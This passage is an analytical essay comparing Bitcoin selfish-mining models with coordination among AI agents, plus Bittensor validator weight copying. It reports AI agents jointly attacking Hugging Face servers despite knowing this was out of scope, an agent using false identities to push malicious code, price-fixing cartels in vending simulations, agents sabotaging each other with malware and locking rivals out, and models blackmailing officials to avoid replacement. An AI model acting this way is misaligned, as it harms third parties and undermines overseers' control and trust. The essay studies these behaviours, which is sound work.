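The volunteers often thought they had little to lose. Many believed the grader would disqualify them because they had already seen an answer obtained by improper means. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which had first proposed one type of experiment, called off its own because it judged the risk to its task greater than the likely benefit. These agents weighed possible losses against benefits, including benefits to other agents. A mining pool could not run on this basis for long, because its members have to pay for electricity.

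The group also had leaders. One agent with an unusually large budget divided the work into projects and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. It had no formal authority over the others, but they may have treated its requests as instructions.

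### Did the agents follow one another?

Some agents cited what others were doing. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. The share rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers.

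Imitation could explain such a rapid rise, but so could hundreds of agents with the same problem learning of a promising solution at the same time. Anderson also points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group consisted largely of agents inclined to join in. Their peers' example may mainly have helped them justify what they were already doing.

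Peer influence could also restrain an agent. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea. Such restraint was rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, but almost all continued, and none tried to alert a human.

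It is also unclear whether the agents benefited from cooperating. Early on 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down before they could submit their work.

### What training may have contributed

OpenAI trains its leading models to work in teams. A model can start several subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found rare cases in which agents had collaborated through improvised channels even when this tool was switched off. Training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI believes the agents first generalised it from training with the official tool, where cooperating is useful.

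In one of the training runs behind the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, increased sharply. The behaviour therefore became worse during training, though subagent training may not have been the cause. Agents had built an earlier message board in May, and the internal model was in training while it existed, so the model could have learned from that experience directly.

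Researchers would have to compare the model with one trained without subagent training to measure how much that training contributed. Neither report makes this comparison, and OpenAI's agreement with the outside investigators excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. Anderson thinks the answer matters because the behaviour would be less worrying if it were a side effect of subagent training than if it were a general strategy that models had learned for earning rewards.

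The agents' behavior also depended on their instructions and working environment. When OpenAI later gave models the system prompt and software from its products, their tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test fell by up to a factor of 100. This experiment measured attacks on infrastructure, so it does not show how much the agents would have cooperated under those conditions.

### Mythos 5 agents in separate test runs

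Later that month, agents running on another company's model coordinated without authorisation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

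Agents in separate runs also worked together. One publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and left behind accounts and materials, which later agents found and used. AISI concludes that the agents did this to solve the challenge. The agent that made the offer could have gained from any reply, and later agents got useful resources without having to create them.

As at OpenAI, some agents believed their task was impossible. An error in the prompt led them to think they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended limits. But AISI saw unsanctioned behaviour even in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed, so the error cannot be the whole explanation. AISI is also uncertain when the agents understood that their actions affected the real world, and how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

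Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses subagent training similar to OpenAI's, but this is unconfirmed. Models from two companies coordinated without permission within a month, so a peculiarity of one training run is a less likely explanation. It is unclear which shared feature was responsible, because both groups of agents had difficult tasks, worked persistently and could find traces of other agents.

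Anderson also suggests that, in general, such groups form because agents that can't reach their goals alone are the most likely to look for help. As models improve, he expects the agents that get stuck to be those with the most ambitious goals, and the groups they form to share those goals. He describes the Hugging Face incident as mixed evidence for this, because that group kept to the modest goal of passing a test. Stuck agents that look for help resemble small miners, who join pools because they would wait too long for a block on their own.

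### Cartels among vending machines

The clearest cases of agents coordinating for profit come from simulated businesses. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, each model runs a vending machine at the same location and tries to make as much money as it can. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its competitors to fix prices.

According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this and other ruthless behaviour, such as lying and refusing refunds, to training specific to running a business and training that taught the model to resist hostile agents. Anderson writes that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. Andon Labs could no longer find the deceptive and power-seeking behaviour. Opus 4.8 also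 made much less money than the previous Opus and Sonnet models in the version of the test without competitors.

The change is evidence that training affects how readily a model forms a cartel, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training Anthropic removed, because successive models differ in many other ways. Some price-fixing remained, so the removed training was probably not its only source. An agent that understands its market can work out for itself that competitors all earn more if they agree on a high price.

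Later Claude models formed cartels too. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to initiate price collusion. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Claude recognised that fixing prices could violate American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. This pattern suggests that it was acting for profit rather than by imitation. As in the Cournot markets, an agent seeking profit has reasons both to join a cartel and to betray it.

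Anthropic found that agents can form a cartel. Three to eight agents sold the same product, with equal costs and instructions to maximise their own profit. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round, agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too. Identical prices alone would be weak evidence of it, because competition also drives sellers with equal costs to the same price. The sign of collusion is a price that stays well above cost.

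### A fight over one server

In the cartels, agents had opposing interests but could all gain from an agreement. Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions could not all be carried out. It gave three copies of the same model access to a server running a Python program and told each to rewrite the program in a different language. The server could run only one version at a time, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed.

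All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work with increasingly aggressive malware while protecting their own. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out of the server. In other runs, all but one agent gave up.

The agents could also reach a truce, which often involved apologising, removing the malicious software and asking a human to decide. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, with each run lasting up to four hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Some Mythos agents locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace, so greater capability did not simply make the agents more peaceful.

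The agents in each run had the same training, but their instructions were enough to divide them, so sharing a model does not guarantee that agents will take the same side. One of the three agents could take over the server without a majority because its administrator rights let it shut out the other two, whereas a miner with a third of the computing power cannot exclude the other miners.

Sharing a codebase can also go wrong when all the agents have the same goal. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together over 12 hours. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but the group accepted few of them, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked extensively on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing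 one agent as chief executive made little difference.

The agents on OpenAI's message board developed rules that let them name an owner for a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to replace the file without permission. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules did not always work as well. One agent gave others only about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan, then took their silence as consent.

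### Using up a common resource

A shared resource can also fail because everyone takes too much of it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) studied this with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, several agents fish in the same lake. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish multiply up to a limit. If the agents hold back, they can fish indefinitely. Most of the models tested exhausted the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents held back more when they could talk to one another, and when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

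A more recent experiment by Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that submitted requests up to 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,500. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often as long as the others did, so the outcome was bad for all of them although nobody intended it.

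Anthropic partly blames the agents' similarity. People facing the same queue might have tried different approaches, and some might have waited. Copies of one model with similar prompts tend to choose the same approach at the same time, so one agent's mistake can become a failure of the whole system.

### Acting alike without acting together

The same similarity appears where agents have nothing to gain from it. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, and over half chose one of the same two types of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could communicate, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. A shared tendency is enough to explain these defections,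 though an observer who saw nothing else might suspect a conspiracy.

Anderson argues that harmful behaviour could spread between agents through messages, or arise because many agents encounter the same feature of a shared environment and react to it in the same way. Cutting off communication would not help in the second case. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, because a monitor running on the same model might fail along with them.

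Communication does not always lead to cooperation. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play 26,880 games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Some pairs exchanged ordinary messages, some exchanged only numbers, and some could not communicate. They also told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. In most games, messages changed how often the agents cooperated, but the direction and size of the effect depended on the model. When at least one agent was selfish, meaningful messages tended to reduce cooperation.

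In the games played only once, agents responded to numbers their partner had produced but not to random numbers the researchers inserted, so they were reacting to something in their partner's messages even though the numbers had no agreed meaning. The four models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, are not the most recent, but the result is a reason not to assume that agents will act together whenever they can communicate.

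About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model, which could explain why so many had the same idea and reacted to the message board in the same way. The shared model alone cannot explain why they divided up the work, accepted assignments or gave up their own chances for others, because they did those things in response to messages. Running the same test with agents from several companies, or with a board that only some agents could read, would help separate the effect of the messages from that of the shared model.

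## Which assumptions of the mining models fail for AI agents?

Eyal and Sirer's formula uses only a pool's mining power and the tie-breaking share to predict whether the pool will profit by withholding blocks. These two numbers are enough because the rules of mining fix almost everything else, including what counts as valid work and how much it pays. The formula also assumes that the pool wants money. Six of these background assumptions matter for AI agents, and most groups of agents meet only a few of them.

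### One reward with a market price

In the basic model, every block pays the same amount in the same coin, so a miner can compare strategies by counting blocks. Because the coin has a price, the miner can also compare its income with its electricity bill, and a pool can divide its earnings among thousands of members. The price may also deter attacks, because attackers would reduce the value of their own coins, as *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) points out.

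Even on blockchains, some gains come from outside the official rewards. Bahrani and colleagues describe an attacker who made $20 million on Ethereum in April 2023 by exploiting a software flaw. The network's penalty for the violation was one ether, worth about $2,600 in early 2025. A penalty that small could deter only someone whose income came from ordinary block rewards.

AI agents may receive a training score, credit for a finished task or time on a server. An agent can use a score to compare its own options, which was enough to produce a threshold in Malenfant's inspection game. But an agent usually can't give part of its score to another in return for help, or exchange credit for server time at a known rate. A coalition of agents therefore has no obvious way to reward its members, and nobody can add up its gains. Agents also lack one reason for restraint that coin owners have, because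 no price falls when agents damage a system they share.

### Income that depends on one's share

*Selfish Mining and Dyck Words in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks* (2019) confirms that a selfish pool can profit from wasting other miners' blocks only after the difficulty adjustment, which restores the total payout per hour. According to Bahrani and colleagues, most research on selfish mining maximises the attacker's share of the rewards, so it can leave the adjustment out.

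Most AI deployments have nothing like this adjustment. In the free-sharing game designed by Yadav and colleagues, an agent's revenue depends only on the tasks it submits itself. The same is true of a coding agent whose score depends on whether its own change passes the tests. Spoiling another agent's work would take effort without raising the agent's own revenue or score.

The assumption holds when agents divide something of fixed size, such as a computing budget. An agent can then gain by wasting a rival's work, even if the group produces less.

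### Work that anyone can check

Checking a block's proof of work takes one hash. A selfish pool relies on this when it hides a valid block, because it can be sure that honest miners will accept the block if it ends up on the longest branch. The pool doesn't have to persuade anyone that the work is good, so the model needs no term for quality or for a judge's opinion.

Some AI work is nearly as easy to check, such as a mathematical proof in a language that a computer can verify, but much of it isn't. *Yuma Consensus*, from the documentation of Bittensor, a network that pays for AI work, contrasts objective services such as data storage with subjective ones such as generated content. Software can test whether a computer still holds a file, but honest judges may disagree about the quality of an essay. A coalition of judges can therefore inflate its friends' scores and pass this off as honest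 disagreement.

If work is difficult to check, agents have easier ways to cheat than withholding. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) lists four main risks for a network that pays for AI work, and withholding is not among them. Participants might return stored or trivial answers for full pay, create many identities, collude with the people who check their work, or pass off a copied model as their own. Bitcoin's design prevents most of these tricks, since a trivial answer fails the hash test, extra identities don't help a miner find more blocks, and the reward for a copied block still goes to the miner who found it.

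### Blocks that replace one another

Each position in the chain holds one block, so if a pool's hidden block wins the position, it displaces the rival block. The pool may also collect the rival block's transaction fees. Bahrani and colleagues call such income persistent, meaning that any block can claim it if no earlier block on the same branch has.

Two pieces of AI work compete like this only if they meet the same need, as two fixes for one bug do. If two agents find different security flaws, both findings count. In the free-sharing game, each task requires four specific pieces of information, so a sales figure can't replace a budget.

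Withholding then obstructs other agents instead of displacing their work. Suppose an agent starts with ten of the 100 pieces. It can hold up about 35% of randomly drawn tasks, because that share requires at least one of its pieces. A miner with a tenth of the mining power can't hold up the chain, because other miners find the next block. The agent's power to obstruct depends on which pieces it holds and whether anyone else has a copy, which makes its position closer to a monopolist's than a miner's.

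### Power that costs money

Mining power is a meaningful quantity because it is scarce. A developer, however, can copy an AI agent for almost nothing, and the copies may add votes without adding independent judgement.

A party's share of the computation would be a closer counterpart to α than its share of the agents, since running agents costs money. But even its share of the computation would be a poor predictor of results. A miner with 30% of the power finds about 30% of the blocks, whatever brand of machine it owns. By contrast, when Anthropic had groups of 80 agents build a game, the number of changes that the group accepted depended heavily on the model. A threshold of "one third" therefore has no meaning for AI agents until someone specifies the quantity it applies to and shows that this quantity determines the outcome.

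### Participants who choose what pays

The mining models assume that miners choose the most profitable strategy. Qubic departed from the prediction because it had reasons to withhold blocks other than its Monero rewards, but it probably still wanted money. With AI agents, even the goal can change with the instructions. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) asked the same models to write strategies for classic games with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude. It then measured how a population's welfare changed as its share of selfish strategies grew. Predicting what a model will do in such a game requires knowing the prompt as well as the payoffs.

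Competition pushes miners to care about income, because those who neglect their income for long may be unable to pay for electricity. Training has a partly similar effect on agents, since it reinforces behavior that earned a high reward. But the reward in training may differ from anything at stake when people later use the agent. Training can also leave habits that persist where they bring no gain, which may be why o3 withheld information in a game where sharing carried no penalty.

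### A withheld block and a withheld fact

The free-sharing game lets us directly compare the two kinds of withholding. If no other miners build on a pool's block in a tie, a pool with 40% of the mining power eventually gains by withholding a block, while a pool with 30% does better by publishing it.

An agent may hold a sales figure that another agent needs. Sharing the figure doesn't change the holder's income. Lying about it doesn't either, because only the recipient is penalized if the figure is false.

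| | Withheld block | Withheld sales figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What others lose | Work on blocks that become orphans | The chance to finish tasks that need the figure |
| What the holder gains | A larger share of the rewards, if it has enough mining power | Nothing |
| What the holder risks | Losing the block to a rival | Nothing |
| Prediction if the holder maximises its own income | Withhold above the threshold and publish below it | Indifference |

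The mining threshold is the point at which the gain from withholding changes from negative to positive. The sales figure has no such threshold, because the gain is zero however many pieces the agent holds and whatever the others do. The payoffs are therefore consistent with the agent sharing all, some or none of its pieces.

Agents differed widely in how they used this freedom. Yadav and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 45% of requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent 8% more pieces than others asked for. A model based on each agent's own income is consistent with both results but doesn't explain them. If the agents had instead maximised the group's revenue, as instructed, they would all have answered every request. The own-income model also fails when agents earn money for each piece they send, since o3 left many requests unanswered under that condition.

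An agent could gain by withholding if the other agents shared only in exchange for something. A model of that case would be a theory of bargaining, in which the outcome depends on how the others respond to a refusal and not on any agent's share of the total.

The ease of copying information does not by itself make the mining model fail for AI agents, because a block is also data and every participant ends up with a copy. Miners compete for the reward attached to the block, which only one of them can have. Withholding by AI agents would be more like selfish mining if releasing information decided who received something equally exclusive, such as credit.

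### When agents compete for credit

Anderson expects that developers may train several agents on a joint task and reward each according to how much it seems to have contributed. This is a forecast, since public information so far shows only the training of subagents that work for a lead agent. Anderson predicts that such training would encourage free-riding, false claims of credit and attempts to hide work from other agents that might steal it. In automated research, for example, agents that can see one another's changes to a shared codebase might learn to disguise their own changes.

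Whether an agent would also gain by wasting other agents' work depends on how the trainer sets the reward. Suppose a team has ten accepted contributions, three of them by one agent, and the trainer divides 100 points in proportion. The agent gets 30 points. If it makes two of its teammates' contributions useless, it has three of the remaining eight and gets 37.5 points, although the team has achieved less. In Bitcoin, this gain appears only after a difficulty adjustment, but here it is immediate. If the trainer instead gives ten points for each accepted contribution, the agent gets 30 points either way and has no reason to interfere.

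The motive for hiding work would still differ from a selfish miner's. An agent may hide its work because others could copy it, whereas nobody can steal a miner's block. Someone also has to judge what each agent contributed, and deceiving that judge might be easier than outmanoeuvring teammates. Anderson doubts that having a second language model check for such behaviour would solve the problem. As long as the behaviour brought high rewards, agents would be under pressure to do it more subtly or to collude in hiding it.

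### Races to be first

When only the first result counts, one agent's result can make another's worthless, as in mining. If a company pays only for the first report of a security flaw, the second agent to report it has wasted its effort. But this normally discourages withholding, since an agent that delays its report gains nothing and may lose the payment.

A selfish miner accepts a similar risk because it can build on its hidden block while others work on an outdated one. A race between agents would have to offer the same advantage for withholding to be worth the risk. For example, an agent might prove a minor mathematical result that makes a larger one much easier, and keep it secret until it had proved both. No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI agents do this.

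Waiting can also pay because the reward grows over time. Bahrani and colleagues describe "timing games" on Ethereum, which now chooses the producer of each block in advance instead of holding a race. A producer who waits a little longer can collect more fees, but the network may reject a block that arrives too late. Researchers have measured higher rewards from such delays. Unlike selfish mining, this kind of withholding doesn't waste anyone else's work or require a minimum share of the network.

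### Bittensor, a market for AI work

Token networks that pay for AI work come closest to the mining models. The best known, Bittensor, pays in a cryptocurrency called TAO. Like Bitcoin, TAO is limited to 21 million coins, and its issuance rate halves periodically. Maymin (2026), who co-owns a project that runs on Bittensor, describes the network as of March 2026 in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*. It had 128 subnets, each devoted to one kind of work, such as generating text or images, and each with up to 256 participants. In every subnet, "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. The network issued about $1.2 million in new coins a day, of which miners and validators each received 41% and subnet owners 18%.

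The number of new coins doesn't depend on how much useful work the miners do. Each miner's income therefore depends on its share, as in Bitcoin, but without a delay while the difficulty adjusts. The reward also has a market price, and the people and companies that run the models presumably want to earn it, so here the mining models would describe the agents' owners rather than the agents.

Bittensor has no puzzle that proves the quality of an answer, so it has to combine the validators' opinions. If each validator had one vote, anyone could gain votes by creating more validators. Bittensor instead weights each validator's opinion by its stake, the amount of TAO that the validator and its backers have locked up, because TAO coins, unlike agents, can't be copied.

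The rule for combining scores is called Yuma Consensus. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that level. Suppose three validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Only a quarter of the stake supports 0.9, but 60% supports a score of at least 0.3, so the 0.9 becomes 0.3. The miner's rating is the average of the three scores, weighted by stake:

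0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26

Without the cut, it would have been 0.41. The miner's pay is proportional to its share of all ratings in the subnet. Validators earn more if they back miners that other validators also rate highly, and they lose income for scores above the limit.

If the generous validator held more than half of the stake, its score of 0.9 would stand. Whoever holds a majority of the stake can therefore get bad work accepted and paid for, whereas a majority of mining power isn't enough to get an invalid block accepted.

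A minority may be able to reach that position. Bittensor compares Bitcoin's 51% attack with what it calls a "40% stake + 30% utility attack" on its own network. In its simulations, if honest validators' scores vary widely, a group with 40% of the stake that does at least 30% of the useful work can become a majority over time. This is possible because rewards add to stake, and because disagreement among honest validators makes inflated scores harder to correct. To keep 60% of the stake, honest participants had to do 60% of the useful work when scores didn't vary, but 73% when they varied widely. The threshold for an attack is therefore lower when work is hard to check, an effect the mining models don't include.

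### Who holds the stake?

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) studied 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

These percentages overstate how concentrated power is among voters, because most of the wallets belong to miners, whose stake gives them no say over scores. Some subnets in the study also had more than 10,000 wallets, probably including many that were no longer active. Stake was still very concentrated among validators alone, with the richest 1% holding 66% of it in the median subnet. Wallets also don't reliably show who controls the stake, since one person can own several, and a validator's stake may come from many backers who could withdraw it.

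Lui and Sun also conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. Among miners, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.5 to 0.8 in most subnets, and the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.1 to 0.3. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a miner's own stake doesn't enter the formula for its pay. The first correlation may arise because miners who earn more also save more. The second relies on a measure of performance called trust, which is the fraction of a miner's score that remains after the cut, so a miner that every validator rated equally badly would have perfect trust.

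The data end just before February 2025, when Bittensor began using a market in subnet tokens, instead of a committee of the largest validators, to divide new coins among subnets. No later study appears to have measured how concentrated the stake is under the new rules.

Stake may not be the only source of control either. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), the subnet developer Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping authority over the network and suspending payments to subnets. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied being able to suspend them. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell by 15% after Covenant's announcement and then partly recovered. Large holders thus have a financial reason to avoid disputes about control, much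 as Bitcoin miners have a reason not to damage confidence in the coin.

### Copied scores

The best-documented abuse on Bittensor is copying. Evaluating miners takes work, and a validator earns more when its scores agree with the consensus. A validator can skip the work by waiting for the others to publish their scores, calculating the consensus and submitting it as its own opinion. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* says, without giving a count, that many large copiers used to earn more per coin than any honest validator.

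The remedy is to encrypt scores and reveal them only after a delay, so copiers have to use old ones. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation behind the network, simulated this with about two days of real scores from 30 subnets. It added an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible scores.

With a long enough delay, the copier earned less per coin than the median validator in 20 of the 30 subnets. In the other ten, no delay tested was long enough. A copier that gave up could back another validator and receive 82% of that validator's earnings per coin, after an 18% fee. Copying remained the better choice in all 30 subnets, because the copier never earned less than 82% of the median. In five subnets where the delay helped, for instance, it still earned about 95% of the median. These figures leave out what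 the copier saved by not evaluating anyone, so they understate how attractive copying was.

Delays also don't help if the ranking of miners hardly changes, because old scores are then as good as new ones. Bittensor therefore advises subnet owners to design tasks on which miners have to keep improving.

The network is also designed to reward validators for backing good miners early. A validator's claim on a miner's success builds up gradually, with each new evaluation normally counting for 10% and the previous total for 90%, so the first backers should benefit most. Learn Bittensor's *Weight Copying* says that these validators earn more than copiers, but Opentensor's simulation casts doubt on whether this is generally true. The rule against high scores also discourages early discovery, because a validator that rates an unknown miner highly before others do exceeds the consensus and loses income.

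Bittensor thus meets several assumptions of the mining models, and a payoff analysis explains why validators copy. But copying is nearly the opposite of selfish mining. Copiers exploit what others publish, and the network responds by making all validators withhold their scores for a while.

### Does the structure carry over without the numbers?

The table compares three settings with the assumptions of the mining models.

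| Assumption | Free-sharing game | Training on relative contribution | Bittensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One priced reward | One score, but no market price | One score, but no market price | Yes |
| Income depends on one's share | No | Yes, if the total is fixed | Yes |
| Cheap checking | Yes | Often not | Depends on the subnet |
| One piece of work replaces another | No | Only if both do the same job | Only in part, since many miners can earn at once |
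| Power is costly and hard to copy | No role, since the number of agents is fixed | Depends on the trainer | Yes for votes, which depend on stake |
| Participants choose what pays | Depends on the model | Training encourages it | Probably, since the owners want income |

People who find the mining models useful for AI agents can concede that none of the numbers transfer. Even within mining, the numbers change with ties, fees and the number of withholders. All versions of the model share a structure in which wasting rivals' work is profitable when income is relative, behaviour can change abruptly at a threshold, and the rule for ties helps set that threshold.

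A designer can look for the same features in a group of agents without knowing exact figures. For example, agents have more reason to rush if a lead agent accepts whichever of two equally good fixes arrives first than if it chooses between them at random. Malenfant's results also show that some agents do change their behaviour at a threshold that depends on their share of the reward.

*Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) shows that such an analysis can work outside mining. Shelby is a network that pays providers to store data and to audit one another. An auditor might save effort by reporting checks it never made, so Shelby also checks the auditors. The paper proves that honest storage and honest reporting are an equilibrium under this design. The result holds against coalitions of up to half of the providers, provided the members can't bind themselves to support one another during audits.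 Whether members can make such commitments would also matter for coalitions of AI agents. But Shelby pays for its services, and whether a provider has stored a file is a question of fact, so the paper shows only that the analysis carries over to a setting that already resembles mining.

Sceptics can reply that without a common payoff, neither the numbers nor the structure of the mining models carries over to AI agents. A threshold is the point where two amounts are equal, so it can't exist without amounts to compare. Tie-breaking matters only to someone who gains by winning the tie. The only remaining lesson is to ask who benefits, and that doesn't require a theory of mining. The comparison could also mislead a designer into adjusting rewards when the cause of withholding lies in an agent's training or prompt.

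Delegation to agents that know more than their supervisor may be a better model than mining for much of what AI agents withhold. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites Anthropic's finding that models from every developer it tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The mining models leave out this relationship because miners have no supervisor to deceive. But the theory of delegation also assumes that agents have their own interests, and it explains o3's refusal to share free information no better than the mining models do.

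The sceptics are right about ordinary teams of agents, which neither divide a fixed reward nor compete for the same slot. Their argument is much weaker for Bittensor, where participants share a common payoff and incentives explain the copying. Training on relative contribution is the hardest case to judge, because it could give agents a fixed reward to divide and also train them to pursue their share of it. Yadav and colleagues and Malenfant rewarded agents for their own results or the team's, never for their share of the total, so their experiments can't show whether agents would learn to waste one another's work.

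## Which remedies from proof of work carry over to AI agents?

Remedies for selfish mining and majority attacks change how the network picks a winning block, what a losing block earns, or how much it costs to take part. Some would work on AI agents for the same reasons they work on miners, but others work only if the agent wants something the remedy can take away.

### Choosing at random between tied blocks

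When two branches tie, Bitcoin miners work on the one they received first, which favours a selfish pool with good network connections. In *Majority Is Not Enough*, Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners instead pass on both branches and pick one at random to mine on. This sets γ, the share of honest mining power that works on the pool's branch during a tie, to 1/2 however well connected the pool is. The pool then needs more than 1/4 of the total mining power to profit from selfish mining.

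Miners can adopt the tie-breaking rule one at a time. If half of the honest miners use it and the pool reaches all the other honest miners first, γ is 3/4 and the threshold is about 17%. *Prevent 'Selfish mining' vulnerability (Eyal & Sirer 2013)*, a request to Bitcoin's developers in November 2013, estimated that the change would take less than five minutes. *Nik Defense* (2023) calls tie-breaking the most accepted defence against selfish mining.

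However, Sapirshtein and colleagues point out that random tie-breaking helps a poorly connected pool, which would otherwise lose most ties, by raising its γ to 1/2. Qubic was poorly connected, and at its average power during the suspected withholding periods, random tie-breaking would have raised its predicted share of the blocks from 24.6% to 30.0%, turning an expected loss into a gain. Ghasemi, Ameri and Meybodi (2026) also note that the threshold of 1/4 falls below 10% in models that give the attacker more options.

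For AI agents, the counterpart is an aggregator that chooses at random between equally good answers. This gives agents less reason to rush, but it also makes waiting safer. An agent that withholds a bug fix until a rival submits an equally good one gets nothing under a first-come rule, but wins half the time under random choice. A designer worried about withholding should therefore prefer the first-come rule, unless some agents can reliably submit first. No published experiment appears to have compared the two rules.

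### Penalising late blocks

Tie-breaking rules don't help when the selfish pool's branch is longer than the public one. Publish or Perish, a defence by Zhang and Preneel, can work in that case too. During the Qubic campaign, the pseudonymous Monero contributor tevador proposed a version for Monero in *Selfish mining mitigations (Publish or Perish)*.

Under this proposal, a block is late if it arrives more than five seconds after another block at the same height, and late blocks add nothing to the weight of their branch. A pool that hides a block until a rival appears therefore risks having its block add no weight. Miners can also include proof of a competing block in the next block they mine, which makes their branch heavier. If one branch is at least three blocks longer than the other, the ordinary longest-chain rule applies, so parts of the network that lost contact can eventually agree.

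The rule reduces the profit from selfish mining but doesn't eliminate it. According to figures that tevador takes from the original paper, an attacker with 48% of the mining power would get about 64% of the rewards instead of 88%. The rule also can't stop a majority attack.

A more ambitious version changes the payments. If several miners find blocks at the same height, they split the reward equally, as long as one of the next 20 blocks records the losing blocks. A miner who waits for a rival before publishing therefore has to share a reward that they would usually have kept whole by publishing at once. The proposal also counts the losing blocks when it sets the difficulty, as Grunspan and Pérez-Marco recommended for Bitcoin. The exact effect on rewards was still unclear because nobody had yet simulated it.

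In the follow-up proposal *Share or Perish (selfish mining mitigation)*, tevador acknowledges that Publish or Perish would not have prevented Monero's deepest reorganisations. Raising the three-block limit would help, but could leave the network split for longer. The new proposal adds partial solutions, each about 16 times easier to find than a block, and counts them towards a branch's weight.

Under the timing rules, partial solutions count only if other miners see them more than five seconds before the block that contains them, and the block itself counts only if it arrives within five seconds of its rival. A pool that waits for a rival block before releasing anything cannot meet both conditions. tevador estimates that an attacker with 33% of the power could replace three blocks about once every ten days, instead of once an hour, and ten or more about once in three years, instead of several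 times a day. These figures come from calculations and simulations, and Lee and Kim still describe defences of this kind as proposals.

A team of agents could copy the idea by requiring its members to post intermediate results and giving less credit for work that appears only after a rival's. But half of a bug fix proves little, whereas a partial solution to a mining puzzle is easy to check and proves that the miner has done some work. An agent could also post plausible notes while keeping the useful part to itself.

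Splitting the reward is even harder to carry over. If two agents that solve the same problem share the credit, neither gains by making the other's answer worthless. But an agent could copy a published answer, reword it and claim half the credit. A miner can't do this, because each competing block needs its own proof of work.

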